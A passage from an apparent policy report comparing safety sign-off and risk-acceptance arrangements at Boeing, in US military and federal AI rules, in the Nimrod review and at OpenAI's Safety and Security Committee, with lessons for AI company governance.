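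The House transportation committee published its investigation of the 737 MAX in September 2020. It had obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees delegated to act for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 737 MAX crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found that several delegated employees knew about the test but did not tell the FAA.

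The survey does not establish that pressure kept them quiet. Like the reviewers at Davis-Besse, they may not have realised how much the result mattered.

### The Caremark duty and the 2021 ruling

Boeing is a Delaware corporation, so shareholders sued its directors in that state's Court of Chancery. They relied on the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a way of monitoring the company's central risks, and not to knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Directors who make that effort but do the job badly have not breached the duty. Kramer Levin, a law firm, noted that the court called this possibly the most difficult kind of claim to win, even while ruling against Boeing's directors.

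On 7 September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the main claim to go ahead. Courts assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what the directors had done. The D&O Diary (2021), a legal blog, explained that the court saw two failures: the board had set up no way to oversee safety before the first crash, and between the two crashes it ignored signs that something was wrong with the aircraft.

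According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board set aside no regular time for safety, and no procedure required managers to bring safety problems to it. Employees' complaints reached managers but not directors. After the first crash, the directors waited almost four weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. They accepted the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

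*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) placed the ruling among several recent Delaware cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson for the employees who do delegated work.

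A second suit had the opposite outcome. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), shareholders including two Ohio public pension funds brought new oversight claims. Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme Court, dismissed those claims on 13 August 2026, according to Nelles, Traps and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. The dismissal is little evidence of how safe Boeing's factories were, because a Caremark claim depends on whether directors acted in bad faith, not on results.

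The Caremark duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to have a safety committee, regular reports and careful minutes. It does not require them to give anyone the power to block a product. An AI company's board could probably satisfy it with a committee that listens to the safety officer and then approves every release. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so outsiders harmed by the company's product cannot use it to sue them.

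### What the committee and the officer could do

Boeing's board had started its reforms well before the ruling. From April to August 2019, a temporary committee reviewed how the company designed and developed aircraft. The board then created the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, which covers design, manufacture, delivery and operation. It also separated the roles of chair and chief executive. All of Boeing's engineers now reported up to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The head of a new safety organisation reported to both the chief engineer and the board committee.

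The chief aerospace safety officer, a post Boeing created in 2021, leads the company's safety programme. In the expert panel's timeline, the officer reports to the chief engineer, with two executives between the officer and the board. The 2019 reforms had given the head of the safety organisation a direct line to the board committee. The panel did not describe any power to hold back an aircraft or slow the production line, or any protection against dismissal. On that description, the officer could advise and report but not refuse sign-off. The employees who did delegated certification worked in the officer's organisation, and some had more formal power than the officer because the law let them withhold an approval.

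The board committee also advised on executive pay. In 2022 product safety made up a third of an operational score, which counted for 15 per cent of the company's target for annual bonuses. The company paid out 116 per cent of the target that year, so safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the award, and an executive who fell short only on safety would have lost very little of it. Executives also had to complete safety training to qualify for long-term awards.

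### The expert panel's findings

The panel began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. It conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed seven staff surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a "disconnect" on safety between senior managers and everyone else at the company. Many employees could not explain Boeing's safety programme, and the company measured its training by how many people finished it rather than by what they learned.

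Boeing had moved its delegated employees out of the design teams' chain of command, and the panel agreed that this had reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. Some delegated engineers had hardly met their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Managers who decided employees' pay and promotion could also end up investigating safety complaints from within their own chain of command. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and followed up those conversations.

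FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated employees and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. An AI law that sends disputes to a regulator would need to require the regulator to hear from the safety officer directly. Otherwise, the company could settle the matter with a senior official.

The panel interviewed one Boeing director but did not report how the board committee handled particular warnings. Its evidence is therefore much stronger on whether the reforms had reached ordinary employees than on whether the directors did their job. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its official response, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (September 2024).

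### How a 737 left the factory without four bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025).

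Boeing workers had found five faulty rivets beside the plug on 1 September 2023. A contract mechanic from Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, recorded replacing them, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The dispute reached higher levels of management over the next two weeks. On 17 September someone wrote in the factory's tracking system that if workers needed to remove the plug, a removal record had to be written first.

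Somebody opened the plug the next day without creating that record. The only employee with real experience of opening these plugs was on leave. On the evening of 19 September, when none of the door team was at work, somebody closed the plug without the four bolts that held it in place. The NTSB never found out who opened or closed it. Because the record was missing, nothing prompted an inspection. The inspector who signed off the area on 20 September checked that the other steps had signatures but did not look at the aircraft, where interior panels already covered the plug. Boeing's engineers later worked out that a single bolt of the right type would have prevented the accident. Without the bolts, the plug moved gradually upwards over roughly 150 flights until it came loose.

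At the Bradken foundry, people approved steel based on false records. At Renton the record was missing, and a missing record can be harder to notice than a false one. Boeing had removal records for 62 earlier occasions when workers opened or removed a door plug. This suggests that staff usually followed the procedure, but nobody could tell from the files how often they had not.

Boeing already knew that the removal procedure was a problem. The instruction ran to more than 50 pages, and Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. It had come up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA from 2018 to 2023 and in 35 Speak Up reports from January 2019 to April 2024. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's fixes, but none worked. FAA inspectors recorded 68 possible violations at Renton in the year to September 2023 and did not mention the instruction in any of them. NTSB chair Jennifer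 Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

### The safety management rule and the accountable executive

Boeing had also promised long before the accident to adopt a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding hazards, assessing their risks, checking that the safeguards work and training staff to report problems. When the FAA asked manufacturers about such systems in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected the benefits to be small. It agreed to adopt one in 2015 as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification failures. The FAA accepted Boeing's system in December 2020, and the company put it into operation in June 2021 but did not plan to bring it fully onto the production line until 2025. None of the 15 production staff and contractors whom the NTSB asked about the system could say what it was.

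After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems. At a hearing on the expert panel's report, an opening statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee called for a system "with teeth". The FAA issued its final rule in April 2024, and Boeing has until 2027 to comply.

The rule requires each company to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its FAA-licensed operations, controls the money and staff for them, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. The executive must sign the company's safety policy and regularly review its safety performance. Other managers run the system day to day and report to the executive. The company must also state which levels of management may accept a safety risk, which is a basic form of formal risk acceptance.

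Unlike a safety officer, the accountable executive must run the business that creates the risk, because only someone who controls the budget and the staff can fix what is wrong. Britain's Senior Managers Regime similarly makes an executive answerable for a whole area of the business. The safety officer and the accountable executive cannot replace each other. Without an independent challenger, the executive hears about risks from subordinates who want to meet the schedule. If no executive is accountable, a safety officer can identify a problem that nobody has a duty to pay to fix.

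The rule does not require the company to give its safety manager access to the board or the power to refuse a delivery. The accountable executive can therefore accept a risk that the safety manager opposes without the directors hearing of it, unless the company has its own arrangements for informing them.

### Production limits and certification powers

After the door plug accident, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. It also required the company to produce a plan for improving quality. Boeing chose six measures of production health, including how much of its workforce was proficient and how much unfinished work remained on each aircraft when it left the factory.

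One of the new controls comes close to a sign-off. A 737 may move to the next position on the production line only after workers finish certain tasks, or after staff assess the risk of moving it without them and plan how to reduce that risk. As with the proposed AI rule, the next step can't happen if nobody acts. The control also applies while workers can still see parts that wall panels will later cover.

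The FAA has since relaxed some of its restrictions. In 2019 it had taken back the power to issue final airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. On 29 September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue these certificates every other week, with the FAA issuing them in the weeks between. In October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, it raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month. The alternating weeks let the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's delegated employees. If its inspectors keep finding more defects on similar aircraft, it has evidence that the Boeing employees are missing defects or letting them pass.

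The output limit probably gave Boeing a stronger reason to change than the shareholders' settlement had, because the company lost sales every month until the regulator was satisfied. The settlement was a fixed sum, paid by the directors' insurers. No safety officer inside Boeing could put comparable pressure on the company.

### Too little power or too little time

Boeing's safety officer had been in the post for less than three years when workers closed the plug without its bolts, so the reforms may have needed more time. The company had lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic, and in 2022 it began hiring people who had never worked in manufacturing. In June 2023, three months before the plug was opened, Boeing used its new safety system to begin a study of part removals, which was the right problem to examine. It had revised the instruction by June 2024, and it also introduced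 extra training for anyone who creates a removal record. Starting the study a year earlier might have prevented the accident.

But Boeing had agreed to adopt a safety management system eight years before it built this aircraft, and had been revising the removal instruction for ten years. A shortage of time does not explain such long delays, or why Boeing held unfinished aircraft in place only after an accident and under pressure from the FAA.

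The other explanation is that the officer had too little power over production. The 2019 reforms changed whom engineers reported to, but the bolts went missing in the factory. Before raising output, Boeing mainly assessed risks to its ability to build aircraft faster, such as shortages of parts or workers. The NTSB found that the company never assessed how hiring so many inexperienced workers would affect quality. The expert panel found detailed procedures for applying the safety system to product decisions, but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety. If Boeing had needed the safety officer's approval for each increase in output, the officer could have withheld it until the company assessed how the hiring would affect quality.

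There is little direct evidence for this explanation, however. Neither investigation's main findings include a case in which the officer tried to slow production and was overruled. A more powerful officer might have approved the same increases. The power to refuse individual aircraft would not have helped either, because the paperwork for this one contained no reason to refuse it.

Lack of power still seems to explain more than lack of time, mainly because the changes that affected production came after the FAA limited output. Boeing's problems with Starliner arose in a different division and under a different regulator, so they are weak evidence about the 737 factory. Boeing's officer most needed power over the pace of work and the experience of the people doing it. In an AI company, that would mean a say over the launch schedule and the staffing of test teams, because an officer who first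 sees a model in the week of its release has to rely on tests that other people may have rushed.

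## Named officials who accept risk in defence and US federal agencies

The aviation rule that Boeing must meet by 2027 requires a company to state which managers may accept a safety risk, but lets the company choose them. The US military sets in advance the rank needed to accept each level of risk, with more senior officials signing for greater risks. Civilian agencies have had rules on managing AI risks since 2024, but several have removed systems from the rules' scope by relabelling them, which doesn't require a waiver.

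### The military's risk matrix

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* is a standard procedure for finding and reducing hazards in weapons, vehicles and other equipment. It dates from 2012, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current version. Gill's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) describes the standard's eight steps. Engineers plan the work, identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and check that the reductions worked. An official accepts the remaining risk in the seventh step, after these checks, and the eighth step is to manage that risk for as long as the equipment is in use.

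Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. A catastrophic accident could kill or totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause a lost working day or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. The standard also has matching levels of environmental damage.

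NDIA, a defence industry association, has published slides with the matrix that combines the two ratings. The probabilities in the first column are the standard's suggested ranges for one item, such as a vehicle, over its life.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
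| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate Pentagon instruction defines who may accept each level of risk, as Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* notes. A programme manager, who runs the purchase of one type of equipment, may accept medium and low risks. A serious risk needs sign-off from a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. In late 2025 the Pentagon began replacing these officers with "portfolio acquisition executives". A high risk needs sign-off from the service's acquisition executive, usually an assistant secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force. For serious and high risks, a representative of the equipment's users must also agree, much as NASA's astronauts must.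 Since March 2007, the accepting official has had to sign before any people, equipment or surroundings are exposed to the hazard.

Suppose the turret of an armoured vehicle can turn while a soldier is leaning into its path. The accident could kill, so it counts as catastrophic. Engineers put the chance at 1 in 200 over the life of one vehicle, which counts as occasional. The risk is therefore high, and the acquisition executive would have to sign to accept it. The engineers then add a switch that cuts the motor when the hatch opens and that fails one time in 100. The chance falls to 1 in 20,000, the risk becomes serious, and the programme executive officer can sign instead. A second switch, equally reliable and independent of the first, reduces the chance to 1 in 2 million. The risk is then medium, and the programme manager can accept it.

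The last step is the doubtful one, because if both switches share a cable, they can fail together, and the true chance may be much closer to 1 in 20,000. Yet because of the optimistic estimate, the decision falls to the person responsible for delivering the vehicle on time, who also has the most reason to believe that estimate. The Navy's submarine programme avoids this problem by giving programme managers no authority over waivers.

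The boundaries between levels are also fairly arbitrary. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range, so engineers could make a fatal accident 500 times less likely without changing who signs. According to a 2005 talk, also published by NDIA, a committee chose the numbers and had too few levels to separate each by a factor of ten. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainable.

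It also matters whether the probability is for one item or for all of them. At 1 in 20,000 per vehicle, an army with 2,000 vehicles has about a 10 per cent chance of a death. The difference is far greater for AI. If one in every 20 million conversations contained a harmful answer, a service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce 50 such answers daily.

Software fits the matrix badly because a new program has no history of failures from which to estimate a probability. The standard therefore rates software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has, from informing a human operator to acting alone. The rating determines how thoroughly developers must analyse and test the software. If they leave out required work on the most critical software, the programme manager must either pay for that work or seek acceptance of a high risk. Under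 such a rule, the AI company that wants to launch before its network-attack test is finished would need its most senior official to sign, even if related tests had found low risk.

The standard may soon change. DeLuca (2024) reported that a working group had reviewed it and found 62 gaps, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition if the group recommended one.

### Authorisation of federal computer systems

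Every computer system a US agency runs needs an authorisation to operate. Staff first classify the system by the harm a breach would do, then choose and install security controls, and an assessor tests them. The authorising official, a senior government employee, receives the security plan, the assessor's findings and a list of unfixed weaknesses with dates for fixing them. That official decides whether the residual risk is acceptable and signs or refuses the authorisation. Deputies may do all the preparation but may not make the decision.

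Auditors found that this process had nearly broken down at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees. In November 2014, OPM's inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for a new authorisation that year lacked one, and recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. OPM kept them running, and in April 2015 its chief information officer extended by memo every authorisation that had lapsed or would lapse before October 2016. The inspector general warned that this could leave up to 23 systems without a thorough security assessment.

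That same month, OPM discovered intruders in its network who had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. They had used a contractor's login, so prompt renewals might not have kept them out. The memo is still a clear example of a signature that only records who is responsible, because it met the formal need for an authorisation without anyone first re-examining each system. The official could also hardly have refused, because switching off the systems would have stopped much of the agency's work. An AI company would face a similar problem if its safety officer had to renew approval for a model that thousands of customers already relied on.

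### Waivers for high-impact AI

AI systems in civilian agencies need this authorisation too, but their AI risks are also managed through a separate process. The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that had many of the same safeguards. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as who gets a benefit. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight, let people appeal and collect feedback from users.

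Under M-25-21, Vought's memo to federal agencies, the impact assessment ends with a formal risk acceptance. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the reviewer's comments must reach the person who signs the acceptance. Vought wants that person to be at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably someone accountable for the AI's intended results. Agencies can therefore leave the worst risks with the manager who wants the tool, whereas the military sends such risks to people well above the programme.

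Only an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard, and the officer may not delegate the decision. The officer must first assess the risk of that system and determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set 3 April 2026 as the deadline for the first summaries. If an agency keeps some uses of AI secret, it must still publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

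This is close to the override in the proposed AI rule, but the chief AI officer is not a safety officer. The same memorandum makes the officer responsible for promoting AI across the agency, so the official who decides whether a safeguard is an unacceptable obstacle is also expected to clear the way for AI use.

Nobody seems to have published a government-wide count of waivers, but there are apparently very few. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 and checked their public lists of AI uses, most of which did not mention waivers. The article describes only one waiver. The Department of Energy waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

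A low number of waivers is a good sign only if agencies have put the required safeguards in place. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 lists. For more than 85 per cent of those already deployed, agencies had left out some of the required information on safeguards. The safeguards may exist even where the information is missing, and agencies compiled most of these lists before the April deadline. In January the FBI had disclosed nine deployed high-impact uses and had not completed the required safeguards for any of them. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) found in August that the FBI's parent, the Department of Justice, had still not published an updated list.

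Agencies have often reclassified systems instead. Some kinds of AI use, such as identifying criminal suspects, count as high-impact unless an official documents that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies had made that finding for 110 uses. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reported that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category.

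Some of these decisions are sensible, such as the Department of Energy's removal of the label from Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, which is rarely used to make decisions about people's rights. Others are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted what it had previously written about the safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tracking tool back to "pilot" status, which can exempt it from the requirements, although the tool had been operating since September 2025.

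Relabelling is attractive because a less senior official can do it and nobody has to defend it every year. A law on AI companies could leave the same gap. If a product manager is allowed to decide that a new model is only a minor update and needs no sign-off, the company will seldom have to override its safety officer. The officer should therefore also have to approve any decision that a release falls outside the rule.

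Agencies also differ in how freely they allow waivers. The National Archives permits them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI policy, including its bans on certain uses. To grant a waiver, the officer must consult relevant officials, document the technical and operational reasons, and stay within the law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

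Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) that the new power has no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. His criticism is strongest for the department's own bans, because a waiver of the safeguards in M-25-21 would still have to meet OMB's government-wide reporting rules.

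### The Nimrod crash and its safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot-air pipe. The aircraft's safety case should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, which was published in October 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary, which calls the aircraft's safety case "riddled with errors". The people preparing the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. The safety case took four years to prepare, and according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review judged it "virtually worthless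 as a safety tool".

Three organisations had approved the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, presented the work as complete although it had left over 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team then rated the fire risk from the pipe as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, gave its support without reading BAE's reports. Each organisation could assume that another had properly assessed the hazards. The gaps were visible in the documents, whereas an honest reviewer of the Bradken foundry's file would have found nothing wrong.

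Toy (2014) reported that ministers accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. In a 2013 speech, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said many of them aimed to clarify responsibility and simplify procedures. The ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), and made named commanders, called duty holders, personally accountable for risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

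There are three levels of duty holder. The delivery duty holder is typically the commander of an air station, the operating duty holder is a more senior officer, and the senior duty holder is the head of the Royal Navy, Army or RAF. Each must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A commander who cannot do so must pass the problem up to the next level, and can stop the flying in the meantime. The duty applies even when there is no decision to sign, as it does under Britain's rules for bank executives.

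A duty holder must run the operation that creates the risk, so the role resembles Boeing's accountable executive more than a safety officer. Duty holders also depend on people they do not control, such as the engineers and suppliers who maintain the aircraft. In 2011–12 the MAA acknowledged that it still had to clarify how responsibilities were divided between these people and the duty holders.

The evidence that the reform worked is mostly opinion. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MEAP17 Report* (2017) found that the people the MAA regulates thought the duty holder model "added real value". They gave this opinion to a panel auditing their regulator, and it does not show whether accidents fell. The model at least corrects the fault Haddon-Cave found, because a duty holder cannot assume the risk belongs to another organisation.

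### When signing makes an official think

Requiring an official to sign for a risk is most likely to change the decision when the official still has other options. A duty holder can ground an aircraft, restrict how crews fly it or ask for money to repair it. The chief information officer of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had few practical alternatives to extending the authorisations. In an AI company, the person who accepts the risk should therefore see the risk statement before the company announces a launch date, and must have the power to delay the launch.

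The signer also needs to see the objection itself. The senior officials who approved the Challenger launch had not seen the objections to it. M-25-21 handles this well because the independent reviewer's comments go to the person accepting the risk.

An official who accepts one serious risk a year will probably read the file, but will start to rely on whoever prepared it if there are ten a week. The military matrix limits this problem by not sending smaller risks to senior officials. An AI company could likewise let managers accept minor risks and send its board committee only the cases where dangerous-capability tests are unfinished or results exceed a threshold. The safety officer would have to assign the risk level, because a launch team that rated its own risk could avoid the board by calling it medium.

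## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a model's release even when the model is within every limit in the company's safety framework. The US military sends its worst risks to senior officials of the same service that wants the equipment, whereas OpenAI's committee sits in a separate nonprofit, and its members may consider only the organisation's mission, not profit, when they decide about safety. This is the fullest test so far of a board-level power to stop an AI release, and the committee has used it. But OpenAI's most serious known incident of 2026 involved models still in testing, and it is unclear what the committee knew about them beforehand.

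### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI's first safety sign-off was a joint arrangement with Microsoft, its largest investor. A Deployment Safety Board with members from both companies was supposed to approve important new models before either company released them. Three disputes from 2022 and 2023 were about whether the board had given this approval.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft first denied and then confirmed it. The journalist Keach Hagey reported the other two disputes in *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but the paperwork that one director,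 Helen Toner, requested covered only one. Altman later told a senior colleague that, according to the legal department, a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review, but the company's top lawyer could not confirm this.

These disputes were about whether an approval existed, not how dangerous the models were. An inspector at a European medicines factory can check for an approval by opening the Qualified Person's register. By Hagey's account, OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test only because an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting.

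The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. In May 2024 the new board set up the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. That September Altman left the committee, and OpenAI made it an independent board committee that could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved, according to the Dutch Tweakers news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

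### How OpenAI decides on a release

The committee is the last of three bodies involved in a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety framework, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

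Staff report their test results and planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and how much risk the safeguards leave. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.

The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge a supervisor's independence by who can fire it, and by that test the group has little. The person accepting the risk is also the one with the strongest reason to launch. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, but the framework does not require leadership to respond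 to recommendations it rejects.

This arrangement improves on the US government's rules for its own AI by having the advisory group decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. A product manager therefore cannot avoid a review by calling the model a minor update. A riskier part of the arrangement lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

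The board committee comes third. Under the framework, it can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI wrote this text in April 2025, before it agreed to give the committee more explicit powers.

OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. The company must record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and may not deploy a model whose risk is above the acceptable level. The document assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, rather than to a named executive. Important changes to it go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

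Critics regard the newer framework as a weaker version of the older one because it applies mostly to models released outside the company and does not commit OpenAI to halting development at the Critical level. OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking the newer framework, so the older framework's stricter promises are harder to enforce. The criticism is only partly fair, because the newer framework covers any single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while the older one covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework, it called the older one "the foundation" of its approach.

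### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to oppose the plan. In October 2025 both agreed, in return for a set of commitments from OpenAI. The commitments to California are set out in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025).

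Under the memorandum, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. Unlike Boeing's directors, they have no duty to shareholders on these matters. A director who votes to delay a profitable model for safety reasons is doing what the company's charter requires.

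The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so the company cannot avoid the committee's control by changing those thresholds. OpenAI must also notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

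The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the committee had three other members in November 2025, all of them OpenAI directors. One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

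The memorandum does not specify what happens if the committee does nothing. Suppose OpenAI wanted to launch a model a week before its network-attack test could be finished. The advisory group could ask for the extra time, and the chief executive could refuse. If a release needs the committee's approval, the launch would be delayed until the committee gave it. If the committee can only object, the launch would go ahead unless its four part-time directors heard of the dispute and acted within days. The answer is presumably in the contract or in the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's powers, but OpenAI had published neither by September 2026.

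The memorandum also contains no procedure for overriding the committee. On paper, this gives the committee one of the strongest safety roles a company can create, since the chief executive cannot sign a risk acceptance and release the model anyway.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the plan, called the approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but noted two sources of commercial pressure. Two-thirds of the company's shareholders can vote to remove up to a third of its directors in any year, though they could not remove Kolter, who is not on that board. The Foundation also owned about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. This financial interest could lead the Foundation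 to favour speed, although its directors must not let it affect their decisions on safety.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever delayed a model, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered the question on 12 May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company over its move away from nonprofit status. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, a model was late because the committee asked for information before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

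This is better evidence than most companies offer about their safety committees, because it comes from sworn testimony and concerns decisions that changed. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because they suggest that OpenAI's staff expect questions from the committee and wait for the answers. The mention of a final review also implies that the committee sees at least some models before release.

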